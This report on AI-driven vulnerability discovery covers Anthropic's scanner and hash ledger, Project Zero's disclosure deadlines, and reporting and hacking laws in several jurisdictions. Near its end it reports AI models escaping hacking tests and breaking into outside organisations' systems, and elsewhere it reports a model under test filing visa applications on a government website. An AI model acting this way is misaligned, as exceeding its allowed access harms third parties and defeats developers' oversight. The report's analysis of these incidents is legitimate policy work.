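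Other maintainers wanted everything the model had found, without waiting for a human check. On 8 October 2026 Anthropic launched OSS Scanner, a free service that periodically scans open-source projects and sends maintainers the model's reports without human review. Help Net Security's *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers* (2026) explains that projects must apply, and that the service is meant for teams that already keep up with verified reports of serious flaws. Maintainers can tell the scanner what to test and how to rate severity, and they can pause the reports or leave the service.

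Unreviewed reports have no mandatory 90-day deadline. If Anthropic later confirms a finding through its normal process, the 90 days may start when it tells the maintainers. This is fair to volunteers, who should not have to meet a deadline for a bug that may not exist. But it also means that Anthropic and a maintainer could both know about a real flaw indefinitely without telling the public.

Penetration testers, who look for weaknesses by attacking systems with permission, checked 97 findings of high or critical severity from an early version of the scanner. Only one was invalid, and 11 were real but duplicated known issues or other findings. Anton Arapov of the OpenSSL Corporation, which supports widely used encryption software, told Help Net Security that Anthropic's raw reports were as good as those from people, and sometimes better. He called the AI reports he had seen about 18 months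 earlier "appalling".

Duplicates may be a bigger problem than that test suggests. According to Infobae's *Anthropic ofrece escaneos gratis de seguridad con IA para proyectos de software* (2026), Anthropic had already sent about 5,000 unreviewed reports to maintainers who asked for them. Its dashboard showed 3,225 direct reports on 2 November, after the company had removed duplicates and some withdrawn findings from its totals. If both figures count the same thing, over a third of the reports were repeats or mistakes, and maintainers may have spent hours on them.

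The direct reports also raise doubts about the promise of human review. Under Anthropic's policy, each report "generally reflects" a finding that a human researcher has confirmed, but most of the reports it had sent by November had not gone through its outside firms. Its own staff may have checked some, but the dashboard does not show how many.

### What the public ledger can prove

Anthropic's ledger of hashes lets outsiders check some of what it later publishes. Anthropic describes the procedure, which works as follows.

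1. Anthropic puts the details of a finding into a text file with a fixed layout. They include the project, the place in the code, a description, the steps to reproduce the flaw, the severity ratings and a separate hash of the demonstration code.
2. It runs the file through SHA-3-512, a public mathematical function that turns any text into a string of 512 bits. The same file always gives the same string, and changing one letter gives a completely different one.
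3. It publishes the string and a date, but not the name of the project.
4. After sending the report to the maintainer, it adds the severity ratings and the date of discovery.
5. When the disclosure period ends, it names the project and normally releases the original file. Anyone can run the file through SHA-3-512 and compare the result with the string in the ledger.

If the file's hash matches the one Anthropic published, Anthropic has not changed the file since then, because nobody has a practical way to construct a different file with the same hash. Anthropic therefore cannot rewrite the description to look more impressive, or raise its original severity rating, undetected.

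The match does not prove that the flaw is real or that Anthropic found it on the date it gives. Anthropic cautions that the "date committed" comes from its own records and can be earlier than the date on which it computed or first listed the hash. An outsider who wants firm proof of timing needs an independent copy of the ledger made at the time.

The ledger also cannot show that Anthropic entered every finding. A hash is evidence only about the file it came from, and the ledger by design lists only findings that Anthropic has reported or plans to report. If the company kept a valuable flaw for itself, the ledger would look the same. To rule that out, an auditor would need access to the records of the model's searches.

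Anthropic can also withdraw an entry before revealing it, for example because the finding was wrong or an edit gave the file a new hash. The withdrawn hash stays on the list, crossed out, but outsiders can't see which flaw it stood for.

Garrity examined the ledger about three weeks after its launch and found it incomplete even by its own standards. It listed 27 fixed flaws, although Anthropic had announced 88 published advisories. It omitted CVE-2026-4747, a serious FreeBSD flaw that Anthropic had publicised in April. Ten findings had passed the 90-day mark without publication, and another 168 would reach it within a month. Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells information about vulnerabilities and so benefits when customers doubt the free sources. But he used public records that anyone could check, and he called the ledger "a meaningful first step".

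Anthropic has since filled many of the gaps. By 2 November the dashboard listed about 95 published CVEs, including CVE-2026-4747, and the company had begun to explain changes to its earlier totals. It still rates severity with a single word, without the underlying scores that Garrity asked for.

It is harder to establish whether Anthropic met the deadlines. The dashboard totals do not include overdue findings. The details that Anthropic says it shows before the disclosure period ends do not include the date it sent the report, so an outsider can't work out when the 90 days are up. Extensions would complicate the count further. Garrity's ten late findings are also uncertain because he does not explain how he calculated his dates.

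Google makes this check easy. Under the trial that Big Sleep joined, it announces within about a week that it has reported a flaw, and names the vendor, the product, the date of the report and the deadline. Google Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency* was still up to date on 3 November 2026. It listed a flaw in Apple's macOS that the team had reported on 30 October, with a 90-day deadline of 28 January 2027.

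Willis argued in 2025 that such a notice does not help attackers, because it contains no technical details. That argument may be weaker now, because someone with a capable model could use the notice to choose a target and pay for a thousand searches of it, as Anthropic did with OpenBSD for less than $20,000. The risk is probably greater for a small open-source project than for Apple's software, which attackers already search constantly. Anthropic could still publish the date of each report without naming the project, which would let outsiders check whether it meets its deadlines while giving attackers very little information.

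## What did Google Project Zero show about one firm setting terms for others?

In 2009, hackers linked to the Chinese government broke into Google through an unpatched flaw in Microsoft's Internet Explorer 6. *Google's Elite Hacker SWAT Team vs. Everyone* (Hackett, 2017) reports that co-founder Sergey Brin wondered why Google's security should depend on other companies' software. Google's researchers began to press those companies harder. The best known of these researchers, Tavis Ormandy, published one Windows flaw after waiting seven months for Microsoft to fix it, and another only five days after reporting it.

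In 2014 Google turned this work into a full-time team, Project Zero. Evans (2014), its first leader, promised that the team would file every bug in an external database and report it only to the vendor. Vendors had 90 days to release a patch, or seven if attackers were already using the flaw. After the deadline, the team published its bug report, including the technical description.

The 90-day deadline was not unusual. Google (2015) called it "middle-of-the-road", since CERT/CC allowed 45 days and the Zero Day Initiative (ZDI), another programme that reports flaws to vendors, allowed 120. But Project Zero enforced its deadline against the largest software companies, none of which had agreed to it. By 2019 most companies that dealt with the team accepted 90 days as an industry standard, according to Motherboard's *How Google Changed the Secretive Market for the Most Dangerous Hacks*.

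### How the rules changed

Google first relaxed the rule in February 2015, after a public quarrel with Microsoft. A vendor that had scheduled a patch could now get 14 more days, and deadlines no longer expired on weekends or US public holidays.

Until 2020, Project Zero's researchers could publish a flaw as soon as the vendor had patched it. Willis (2020) announced that the team would wait the full 90 days even if a patch came early. Some vendors had been "papering over the cracks", fixing the reported symptom but not its cause, and the team wanted to give them time for a thorough repair. It also hoped vendors would work faster, because a patch on day 20 would give customers 70 days to install it before the team published the details.

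A year later, Willis (2021) reported that the incentive had not significantly changed how fast vendors developed patches, and vendors still complained that details appeared before most users had updated. The team therefore kept the 90 days for writing the patch and added a separate 30 days for installing it. Willis planned to shorten both periods, probably to 84 and 28 days in 2022, but the 90-day deadline was still in force in 2025.

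| Rule in force | Details public if the patch comes on day 20 | Details public if a promised patch comes on day 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | From day 20 | Day 90 |
| February 2015 to 2019 | From day 20 | From day 100 |
| 2020 | Day 90 | Day 100 |
| Since 2021 | Day 50 | Day 120 |

Under the July 2025 trial, the team announces each report within about a week. This addresses a different delay, which Willis calls the "upstream patch gap". A chip maker may finish a patch long before the phone makers that use its chips pass it on to their customers. With early notice, phone makers know that a patch is coming, and outsiders can measure how long it takes to reach a device.

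### Did the deadline make vendors faster?

For more than a decade before Project Zero, Google's researchers let vendors choose when to publish a flaw. Project Zero says that many fixes took over six months and some never came. Of the 1,927 flaws it counted between February 2015 and July 2025, vendors fixed 1,629 within 90 days and another 238 during a 14-day extension. The team published the other 60 without a patch.

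The team therefore puts the share of bugs fixed on time at 96.9%, but without the extension it is 84.5%. The lower figure hardly changed in ten years. In February 2015, Google reported that vendors had fixed 85% of the first 154 repaired bugs within 90 days. Vendors may have adapted almost at once, since they met the deadline for 95% of the bugs filed and repaired after 1 October 2014. Some may also have used the extension simply because it was available.

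Average repair times fell from 67 days for bugs reported in 2019 to 52 days for those reported in 2021, according to Schoen (2022). But about two-thirds of that improvement came from a mixed group of vendors outside the four with the most reports. The group's average dropped from 63 days to 29, though Schoen warns that the team may have been examining different products in that group by 2021. Apple became seven days faster and Microsoft nine, while Google became four days slower.

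The team's better evidence that the deadline caused faster repairs comes from comparing vendors with their own earlier records. Over seven years, one vendor's response time for the same product fell by 40%, and another began releasing security updates twice as often. The team doesn't name either vendor. eWeek's *Software Flaw Disclosure Deadlines Raise Vendor-Researcher Tensions* offers some support from outside Google. It describes a study of nine years of ZDI data, which found that vendors produced patches faster once they faced deadlines.

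Google Project Zero acknowledges that some vendors prioritized its reports over those that had no deadline, which may have delayed fixes for bugs other people reported. The deadline probably got the team's own findings fixed sooner, but it is less clear that vendors became faster overall.

Schoen's browser figures suggest that a deadline can help most in the wait between a public patch and its release to users. WebKit, Apple's engine for Safari, took an average of 12 days to produce a public patch and another 61 to release it to users. Chrome took 5 days and then another 25. A company can shorten this wait by changing its release schedule, and a threat of publication gives its managers a reason to do so.

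### The quarrels with Microsoft and Apple

On 11 January 2015, Project Zero published a flaw in the way Windows handles user profiles at login, along with sample code. Microsoft had asked Google to wait two days, until it released the patch in its regular monthly update. Chris Betz, who led Microsoft's security response team, wrote in *A Call for Better Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (2015) that the decision felt "less like principles and more like a 'gotcha'". He argued that most customers can do nothing until a patch arrives, and that criminals attack flaws more often when the details are published before the patch. He also thought it was wrong for a company to look for flaws in competitors' products and then press those competitors to meet its timetable.

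Google argued that attackers often already knew about the flaws it found in popular products, and that deadlines worked best when enforced consistently. An exception for Microsoft would have encouraged every other vendor to ask for one. In *A Call for Better Vulnerability Response* (2015), Errata Security had little sympathy for Microsoft and accused it of having forced its own self-serving disclosure policy on the industry ten years earlier.

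Microsoft was right that Google should have waited those two days. Waiting would have done the public very little harm, and the 14-day extension that Google introduced a month later covers exactly this situation, though Google still decided when the time ran out. Grooten (2015), in *Google relaxes disclosure policy following criticism*, considered the extension a reasonable concession that left the main message intact.

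Google was also firm with the internet company Cloudflare in 2017, after Ormandy discovered that its servers were leaking customers' private data. Cloudflare stopped the leak in less than an hour but wanted more time to clear copies from search engines. Google insisted on publishing within a week of the discovery. Matthew Prince, Cloudflare's chief executive, told Hackett that the company had initially lost about a month of growth because of the episode, but that Google had been right about the timing.

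In 2019, Apple objected to Google's account of attacks on iPhone users. Beer (2019), a Project Zero researcher, described hacked websites that had attacked visitors' iPhones with five exploit chains that used 14 flaws in all. Google had reported the unpatched flaws to Apple on 1 February with a seven-day deadline, and Apple released a fix on 7 February. In the post, published in late August, Beer wrote that the attackers had spent at least two years trying to hack iPhone users in certain communities.

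Apple's *A message about iOS security* (2019) accused Google of creating a "false impression" of mass exploitation. Apple said the attack involved fewer than a dozen websites with content related to the Uighur community and lasted about two months. Apple also said it was already fixing the flaws when Google approached it.

The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. Beer's timeline shows which versions of the iPhone's software each exploit chain could attack between September 2016 and January 2019. That is good evidence of a long effort to develop exploits, but not that the websites were active throughout. Apple had an obvious interest in making the attack sound small. Google had an interest too, because it makes Android, the iPhone's main competitor, and its post was the first account most iPhone owners heard.

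### A counterterrorism operation and a volunteer project

In March 2021 MIT Technology Review reported that Google had shut down a Western government's counterterrorism operation. Project Zero and Google's team for tracking government-backed hackers had uncovered a group using 11 zero-days against iPhones, Android phones and Windows computers. Vendors patched the flaws, and Google published its findings without saying who the hackers were. According to the magazine, some Google employees thought counterterrorism work should be exempt from disclosure, while others thought the company had every right to protect its users.

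A researcher at a firm that sells exploits to governments had made a similar complaint to Motherboard two years earlier, saying that Project Zero sometimes destroyed tools used against terrorists and dangerous criminals. The researcher also admitted that scarcer flaws fetched higher prices and that Project Zero was "making us all rich".

The case for patching is that the same flaws exposed everyone else's devices to any other group that found them. An exemption would also have required Google to decide which governments deserved one. But Google could not know what the operation might have prevented. It also made the decision alone, while several US agencies make this kind of decision together in the Vulnerabilities Equities Process.

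In late 2025 Google clashed with the volunteers behind FFmpeg, the video library in which Anthropic's model later found an old flaw. Google's AI bug-finding tool, Big Sleep, had reported a flaw in FFmpeg's decoder for a format used in 1990s LucasArts games. The developers fixed it but objected publicly that one of the world's richest companies, which uses FFmpeg itself, was giving volunteers more work and a deadline. They wanted Google to send patches or money with its reports.

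Google's defenders replied that an attacker could put the old format into a new file, so the flaw mattered even if nobody played the games. They were right, and keeping quiet would not have removed the danger. Project Zero says it often suggests patches and works with maintainers on difficult repairs. But the volunteers had a good case about the deadline. A deadline can push a company to hire engineers or release updates more often, but an unpaid maintainer may only be able to work another evening.

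### Did Google treat its own products alike?

Project Zero applies the same deadlines to Google, which has missed some of them. On 3 November 2026, Project Zero listed six unfixed flaws that were past their deadline. Five were in Google's Pixel phones or its Android operating system, and two of those had been open for 231 days. Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency 2025* shows that three flaws in BigWave, a component of Pixel phones, took about 200 days to fix. Between 2019 and 2021, Google had fixed flaws faster than Apple and Microsoft, taking 44 days on average compared with 69 for Apple and 83 for Microsoft.

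The team does not appear to hide Google's failures, but giving every company the same deadline does not ensure that their products get equal scrutiny, because the researchers largely choose their own targets. Of just over 100 flaws they reported in the first ten months of 2026, about 40% were in Apple's products and roughly one in eight in Google's. From 2019 to 2021 they reported 76 flaws in the iPhone's operating system and 16 in Android phones. Schoen attributes that gap to Apple updating apps such as Safari together with the operating system, which Google does not do.

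The share of listed flaws that are in Google's own products varies a good deal. When the 2025 trial began, Ian McKellar, a reader commenting on Schneier on Security's *Google Project Zero Changes Its Disclosure Policy* (2025), counted half of them as Google's own. He still did not regard Google as neutral, because it benefits when people lose confidence in competitors' products. In *Good Article About Google's Project Zero* (2017), Bruce Schneier praised the team's work but thought it would face accusations of targeting competitors for as long as it belonged to Google.

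### What restrained the team, and what changes with thousands of findings

Project Zero's rules made it hard for the team to favour particular companies. Anyone could see on its public tracker when a deadline expired and whether the team had extended it. Willis wrote in 2020 that the team wanted to apply its deadlines "without fear or favour", and a visible exception for a friendly company would have damaged that claim. However, the tracker could not show flaws that the team had never reported.

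Project Zero's researchers made that kind of secrecy harder. There were only about a dozen of them, many well known, and Evans had recruited them with a promise that they could work in the open. A manager who wanted to keep a flaw quiet would have had to persuade the person who found it, whose reputation depended on publishing. But when a model finds thousands of flaws, few employees may have read any particular report, and none of them may feel that it is theirs.

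Google Project Zero's deadline was also safer because the team published few unfixed flaws. It argues that publishing a "small number" gives attackers little help, and it had published only 95 in its first eleven years. Of the findings Anthropic had reported by May 2026, more than 900 still had no known patch in November. Some of those are duplicates or false alarms, but publishing the rest under Project Zero's rule could have exposed several times as many unfixed flaws as the team had in its history. A developer with that many findings has good reason to make exceptions, and outsiders would struggle to tell which were justified.

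The team's argument also depends on exploits being hard to write. Ben Hawkes, who led Project Zero in 2019, told Motherboard that very few people could turn one of its reports into a working attack, and that those people could probably find flaws of their own. Since then, Mythos Preview has turned known Linux flaws into exploits quickly and cheaply. If attackers can use similar models, publishing a report on day 90 helps many more of them than it did in 2019.

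Reputation probably survives the increase best, because an AI developer also needs vendors and customers to trust it. But Google had another reason to be fair, since other companies' researchers could search its browser and phones for flaws and hold it to the deadlines it had made normal. A developer that mainly sells access to its models has fewer such products, so it has less to lose from setting strict rules for other companies.

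## Does the law require a developer to report a flaw it has found?

No general law in the United States requires someone who finds a flaw in another company's software to tell the vendor, its customers or the government. Google had no general legal duty to report the flaws Project Zero found, and Anthropic and OpenAI have none today. The European Union has introduced strict reporting duties, but they fall mainly on companies that make or sell the product. China's rules go further and also limit whom a finder may tell.

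### The United States and the duty to rescue

American reporting laws mostly concern harm that has already happened. A listed company must tell investors about a serious cyberattack on itself, and state laws require firms to notify people whose personal data has leaked. An AI developer that finds a flaw in someone else's router has suffered neither an attack nor a leak, so neither duty applies. President Trump's June 2026 executive order on AI and cyber defence did not fill this gap because participation by developers was voluntary, according to Business Standard's *Trump orders US agencies to partner with AI firms on cyber defence*.

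The common law, which judges have built up from past cases, does not require a developer to report a flaw either. It generally imposes no duty to save a stranger, even when doing so would be easy. In *Yania v. Bigan* (1959), a man drowned after jumping into a water-filled trench on another man's land, and Pennsylvania's highest court held that the landowner had no duty to pull him out. A few states require people to help in an emergency. Vermont's law covers people in danger of grave physical harm, and the maximum fine for breaking it is $100.

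The law generally allows a developer that knows of a flaw in a hospital's software to keep quiet, even though a warning would take almost no effort. This changes if the developer created the danger or has a special relationship with the person at risk, but a developer that only found the flaw did not write the faulty code and usually has no dealings with the people who run it. A contract could create a duty to a particular customer.

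Another exception applies to someone who has begun to help. In *Indian Towing Co. v. United States* (1955), a tug ran aground after a Coast Guard lighthouse went dark, and seawater damaged the cargo. The Supreme Court held that the Coast Guard did not have to provide a light, but once it had provided one and sailors relied on it, the Coast Guard had to take reasonable care to keep the light working or warn them that it was out.

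A maintainer or user might argue that publishing a disclosure policy commits a developer to reporting flaws with reasonable care. The Restatement (Second) of Torts, an influential summary of American case law, sets out what they would have to prove. The developer must have taken on a service that it should have recognised as necessary for someone's protection, and performed it carelessly. That carelessness must have increased the risk of harm, or the harm must have happened because somebody relied on the service. The harm must be physical, which covers injuries and damaged property but not lost sales.

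Most maintainers would struggle to prove reliance, because they can't have changed their plans in response to a finding they don't know Anthropic has. If Anthropic stays silent, the flaw also remains about as dangerous as it was before the search. The wording of the policies doesn't help maintainers either, since Anthropic only "aims" to do much of what it describes and OpenAI tells readers not to rely on its policy at all. The Restatement leaves open whether a promise alone counts as a service.

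A project that uses OSS Scanner, Anthropic's free scanning service, would have a better argument. Suppose its maintainers cancel a paid audit because Anthropic is scanning their code, and Anthropic then carelessly fails to pass on a serious finding. The maintainers relied on the scans, and the audit might have caught the flaw. If an attack using that flaw later injured a hospital patient, the patient might have a claim against Anthropic. No American court seems to have decided a case like this, and a published policy alone would probably not be enough to support a claim.

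### The EU's duties on manufacturers

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) covers most commercial software and hardware that connects to a device or network. Its heaviest duties fall on the manufacturer, the company that markets the product under its own name. Manufacturers based elsewhere must also comply if they sell in the EU, as Penningtons Manches Cooper's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) explains. Since 11 September 2026, a manufacturer that learns of an "actively exploited" flaw in its own product has had to report it in three steps.

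1. Within 24 hours, it sends an early warning and lists the EU countries where it knows the product is available.
2. Within 72 hours of learning about the attacks, it describes the product, the flaw and the exploit in general terms, along with anything users can do to protect themselves.
3. Within 14 days of a patch or other remedy becoming available, it sends a final report on the flaw's severity, the remedy and, if known, the attacker.

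The reports go to a national computer security incident response team (CSIRT) and normally also to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The manufacturer must also warn affected users.

A flaw counts as actively exploited only if there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has used it without the system owner's permission. Mondaq's *Ready, respond, report* points out that a zero-day with no such evidence does not by itself trigger the reporting duty. So if a model finds a flaw before any attacker does and Anthropic reports it to the vendor, the vendor does not have to tell the authorities unless it learns of an attack.

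A second duty starts on 11 December 2027. A manufacturer that identifies a flaw in a component of its product will have to report it to whoever makes or maintains that component, including the maintainers of an open-source library, even if the flaw has not been used in an attack. It must also share any fix it has written. The European Commission's July 2026 guidance allows some exceptions. According to Addleshaw Goddard's *EU Cyber Resilience Act*, a manufacturer need not report a flaw if it can confirm that the maintainers already know about it, or if the component no longer has a maintainer.

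Importers and distributors will have a similar duty to tell manufacturers about flaws they learn of. A shop that learns of a flaw in a router it sells, for example, will have to tell the manufacturer. An AI developer that finds the same flaw does not have to tell anyone, because it neither makes nor sells the router.

But AI developers also make software. Addleshaw Goddard explains that the Act covers apps people install on their own devices, though generally not websites they use through a browser. If Anthropic's model finds a flaw in a library that Anthropic's desktop app contains, the company will have to report the flaw as a manufacturer. The maximum fine for failing to report is €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

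This duty could cover some of the most important findings, because popular libraries are used in so many products. However, the Act sets no fixed deadline for telling a component's maintainers. Products on the market before 11 December 2027 are also exempt from this duty unless the manufacturer substantially modifies them after that date. The duty also doesn't cover flaws in software that the developer doesn't build into its products, such as a rival's operating system.

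A finder with no duty to report a flaw can still do so voluntarily. Under NIS2, the EU's general cybersecurity directive of 2022, each member state must name a CSIRT that can act as an intermediary between finders and vendors. Anyone may report a flaw to it, anonymously if they wish. The Cyber Resilience Act adds another voluntary route and provides that a report does not in itself increase the reporter's liability. But ENISA's *Frequently Asked Questions*, updated on 15 October 2026, listed voluntary reporting as a future feature of its new platform.

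Later changes have not extended the duties to outside finders. In December 2025, the Commission adopted rules on when a CSIRT may delay sharing a report with other countries. A provision that took effect in August 2026 aligned the AI Act's cybersecurity requirement with the Cyber Resilience Act, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation*. The broader Digital Omnibus would create a single entry point for incident reports, according to CENTR's *EU Policy Update November 2025* (2025). This would change where companies send their reports but not which flaws a finder must disclose.

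### China's 2021 rules

China's Regulations on the Management of Network Product Security Vulnerabilities took effect in September 2021. They require a company that provides a network product in China to report a flaw in it to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days of learning about it, even if no one has exploited the flaw and no patch exists. If the flaw is in another company's component, the provider must also tell that company immediately.

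The rules encourage, but do not require, a firm that finds a flaw in someone else's product to report it to the vendor and the ministry. The firm generally may not publish the flaw before the vendor has a fix, although it can ask for an exception, which the vendor and the authorities must assess. It also may not release tools designed to exploit the flaw, or tell any foreign organisation or person other than the product's vendor about an undisclosed flaw.

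A Chinese AI developer that found a flaw in an American company's product could therefore tell that company, but until the flaw was public it could not warn a German bank that used the product or ask CERT/CC to coordinate the repair.

Some evidence suggests that Chinese intelligence agencies benefit from the mandatory reports. In its 2022 *Digital Defense Report*, Microsoft noted that China-based hackers had used more zero-days over the previous year, and thought the new rules were a likely reason. *Sleight of Hand*, a 2023 study by Dakota Cary and Kristin Del Rosso for the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, traced the reports' path from the ministry's database to organisations that included part of the Ministry of State Security, China's civilian intelligence agency.

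The second study is better evidence than Microsoft's explanation, which depends mainly on timing. Chinese hackers could have found or bought more flaws for other reasons. But even if reports can reach an intelligence agency, that does not prove the agency used a particular report in an attack. Companies should at least assume that Chinese intelligence officers can read what they send to the ministry.

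This is a problem for American developers that want to disclose flaws responsibly. If Anthropic reports a flaw to a Chinese router manufacturer, the manufacturer must pass it to the ministry within two days, perhaps months before customers have a patch. Keeping quiet would avoid this but leave the routers unpatched, including those outside China. As AI developers report more findings to Chinese vendors, the ministry will learn of more flaws before they are fixed.

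Dozens of security experts raised a similar objection to the EU's draft Cyber Resilience Act, warning in an open letter in October 2023 that governments could misuse reports of unpatched flaws for spying. The EU's system is much narrower, since it requires reports only when attackers are already using the flaw, and ENISA must set up strict security rules for sharing those reports. Even so, the Act's reporting articles do not expressly ban using the reports for intelligence.

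### Do AI laws or the White House mandate cover these flaws?

The new laws on frontier AI deal with dangerous models and the harm they cause. The EU AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess the risks those models pose and to report serious incidents, including deaths, serious damage to property, and serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. A flaw that a model has found but nobody has exploited is not such an incident.

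California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", or 24 hours if it creates an imminent risk of death or serious injury. These incidents include a loss of control over a model that results in injury. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, requires developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours.

These laws may still lead developers to reveal how good their models are at hacking, because that affects the risks they have to assess. A regulator could learn that a model finds serious flaws in browsers without learning what any of those flaws are.

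The White House's demand of 9 October 2026 is less precise. *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) reports that Anthropic had told the government about "unauthorized and fraudulent use" of government and other systems. One model under test had submitted 20 visa applications through the State Department's public website. The White House Super Intelligence Force, a new task force on advanced AI, responded that AI companies must immediately disclose "incidents involving their models" and repair the harm, a process it called "not optional".

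A model breaking into a live server while looking for flaws is plainly an incident under this demand. Finding a flaw in a downloaded copy of a program probably isn't, because nobody has used a system without permission and there is no harm to repair. But the task force did not define "incident", so it could try to apply the word more broadly. It also named no penalties and cited no statute in its statement, so it is doubtful that a court would punish a developer for staying silent.

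### One flaw under three sets of rules

Suppose an AI developer's model finds a serious flaw in a widely used open-source library on 1 February 2028. Volunteers maintain the library and make no money from it. The table shows what an AI developer operating in each place would have to do if the rules don't change.

| Situation | United States | European Union | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer has only found the flaw | No general duty | No duty to report | Encouraged to report, with limits on publishing and sharing |
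| Its own app, launched in January 2028, contains the library | No general duty | Must tell the maintainers | Must tell the ministry by 3 February and the maintainers immediately |
| Attackers start using the flaw against that app | No general duty to report the flaw, though a data leak may require notices | Must send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours of learning of the attacks | No new deadline for reporting the flaw, because the first one has passed |

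If attackers used the flaw only against another company's product, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act would require that company to report it. Addleshaw Goddard notes that a manufacturer has to report an exploited component only when attackers have exploited it in the manufacturer's own product. Mondaq's *The EU Cyber Resilience Act's Vulnerability And Incident Reporting Requirements* explains that the Act doesn't cover open-source software that nobody monetises, so the volunteers would have no such duty. A foundation that supports the library might have limited duties as an "open-source software steward".

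A finder in China can face strong pressure to tell the government about a flaw. On 24 November 2021, a security engineer at Alibaba Cloud privately reported a severe flaw in Log4j, a free and very widely used logging library. He told the Apache Software Foundation, the American non-profit that maintains it, as coordinated disclosure normally requires. In December, Chinese media reported that the ministry had suspended Alibaba Cloud from a cybersecurity partnership for six months because the company had not promptly told the ministry as well. The rules only encouraged finders to tell the ministry, but if Alibaba Cloud used Log4j in its own products, it may have missed the two-day deadline.

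## What can a developer be sued or prosecuted for?

A developer with no duty to report a flaw can still break the law by how it finds the flaw or what it does with it afterwards. The risk is lowest when a model studies the developer's own copy of a program, as Anthropic's did with OpenBSD, and much higher when a model enters someone else's computer, as several did in 2026. Keeping or publishing a flaw can also lead to a lawsuit, but courts have decided very few such cases.

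### Studying a copy of the program

Open-source licences allow anyone to read and test the code, so searching a project like OpenBSD for flaws carries almost no legal risk. Commercial software usually comes without readable source code, and finding flaws in it often requires reverse engineering, which means working backwards from the finished program to learn how it works. Copyright, contract and trade-secret law can limit reverse engineering.

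The US Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) of 1998 bans people from bypassing a technical lock that controls access to a copyrighted work, such as the encryption on a phone's built-in software. A court can award the owner up to $2,500 for each violation, and deliberate violations for profit are a crime. But the Librarian of Congress can grant exemptions every three years. An exemption for good-faith security research took effect in 2016 and has been renewed until October 2027.

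To qualify for the exemption, researchers must have obtained the device lawfully or have permission from the system's owner, and must work in a setting designed to avoid harm. They must also use what they learn primarily to make such devices, or the people who use them, safer. A developer that reports its findings should meet this last condition, but one that broke a phone's encryption, found a flaw and kept it for its own advantage might not. Keeping the flaw secret could therefore make the search that found it illegal. No court seems to have decided how long a finding can go unreported before the exemption is in doubt.

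Vendors have had mixed results with copyright claims. In 2019 Apple sued Corellium, which sells virtual iPhones to security researchers. A federal appeals court largely sided with Corellium in 2023, holding that its copies of the iPhone's operating system were fair use, but sent some questions back to the lower court. The companies had already settled the DMCA claim, so no court decided whether Corellium had illegally bypassed Apple's software locks.

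Contracts may be a bigger obstacle, because many software licences forbid reverse engineering and American courts have enforced such terms. In *Bowers v. Baystate* (2003), an appeals court upheld a contract claim against a company that had taken apart a rival's program and built a competing one. The jury had valued that claim at about $3.8 million. A vendor would struggle to prove similar losses against someone who only looked for flaws, but it could still cancel the licence or ask a court to stop the work. Under European law, by contrast, a licence cannot stop a lawful user from observing and testing how a program works, although more conditions apply to taking its code apart.

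Trade-secret law is the smallest of these problems. The US Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 expressly treats reverse engineering as a proper way to learn a secret. That protection does not apply if a developer receives code in confidence and then publishes what it finds there.

### What Anthropic's rule on permission leaves out

Anthropic's disclosure policy, which covers closed-source software only with "appropriate authorization", is more cautious than American law. The policy does not define authorisation or specify who must give it.

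Some of the most important commercial products are partly open source. Chrome and Safari use open-source engines, and much of Android is open source, so Anthropic can search that code without asking permission. Windows is closed, but Anthropic could get permission to study it from Microsoft directly or through a bug-bounty programme, in which a vendor lets outsiders look for flaws under its rules and often pays them. Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* makes a similar offer to people who test Anthropic's own systems. The company presumes they are acting in good faith if they follow its rules, but keeps "final and sole discretion" to decide.

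Permission like this comes with conditions. Apple's bounty programme, for example, requires researchers to keep a flaw confidential until Apple publishes its security notice. A developer that accepts such a condition cannot also promise to publish after 90 days.

The wording leaves a more serious gap. A model testing an open-source program on a Windows computer might accidentally find a flaw in Windows itself. If Anthropic had no permission to study Windows, its policy would not apply, including its aim of telling the vendor quickly and its 90-day deadline. Anthropic would probably tell Microsoft anyway, but a rule meant to stop unauthorised searches shouldn't also release the company from its promises about what it finds. Anthropic could fix this by applying the policy to all flaws, however it learns of them.

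### Testing someone else's running system

The main American anti-hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) of 1986, punishes anyone who intentionally accesses a computer "without authorization", or "exceeds authorized access", and obtains information. Victims can also sue, usually only if they lost at least $5,000 in a year. The Act hardly matters to a developer that tests software on its own machines, because the developer can authorise its own access.

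The Supreme Court narrowed the Act in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, had looked up a licence plate in a police database for money. The Court held, six to three, that he had not violated the Act, because he was entitled to use the database and the Act did not punish him for using it with a bad motive. The ruling protects a researcher who breaks a website's terms of use while viewing pages open to them, but not one who gets past a password. The Court left open whether a written ban can make access unauthorised when no technical barrier exists.

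In May 2022 the Justice Department told federal prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. The policy's definition of such research closely follows the DMCA exemption, including the condition about using the results to improve security. But the department can change the policy at any time, and the policy doesn't bind state prosecutors or stop a company from suing.

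The UK's Computer Misuse Act 1990 has no defence for good-faith research, though Dan Jarvis, then the security minister, said in December 2025 that the government was considering one. Belgium has protected researchers since 2023 and Portugal since December 2025, both under strict conditions. Portugal's law covers researchers who report a flaw immediately, do no damage and seek no gain beyond their normal pay, so a developer that took months to report its findings would not qualify.

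### Whose intent counts when a model breaks in?

In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from a test of their hacking skills and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. Anthropic then reviewed its own tests and found that its models had entered the systems of three organisations, two of which had not noticed, according to Mondaq's *AI Gone Rogue* (2026). The Los Angeles Times' *AI agents are hacking companies. Who's legally responsible?* (2026) reports that Meta and Google have made similar disclosures. In each case, nobody at the company had decided that the model should leave the test and enter someone else's computer.

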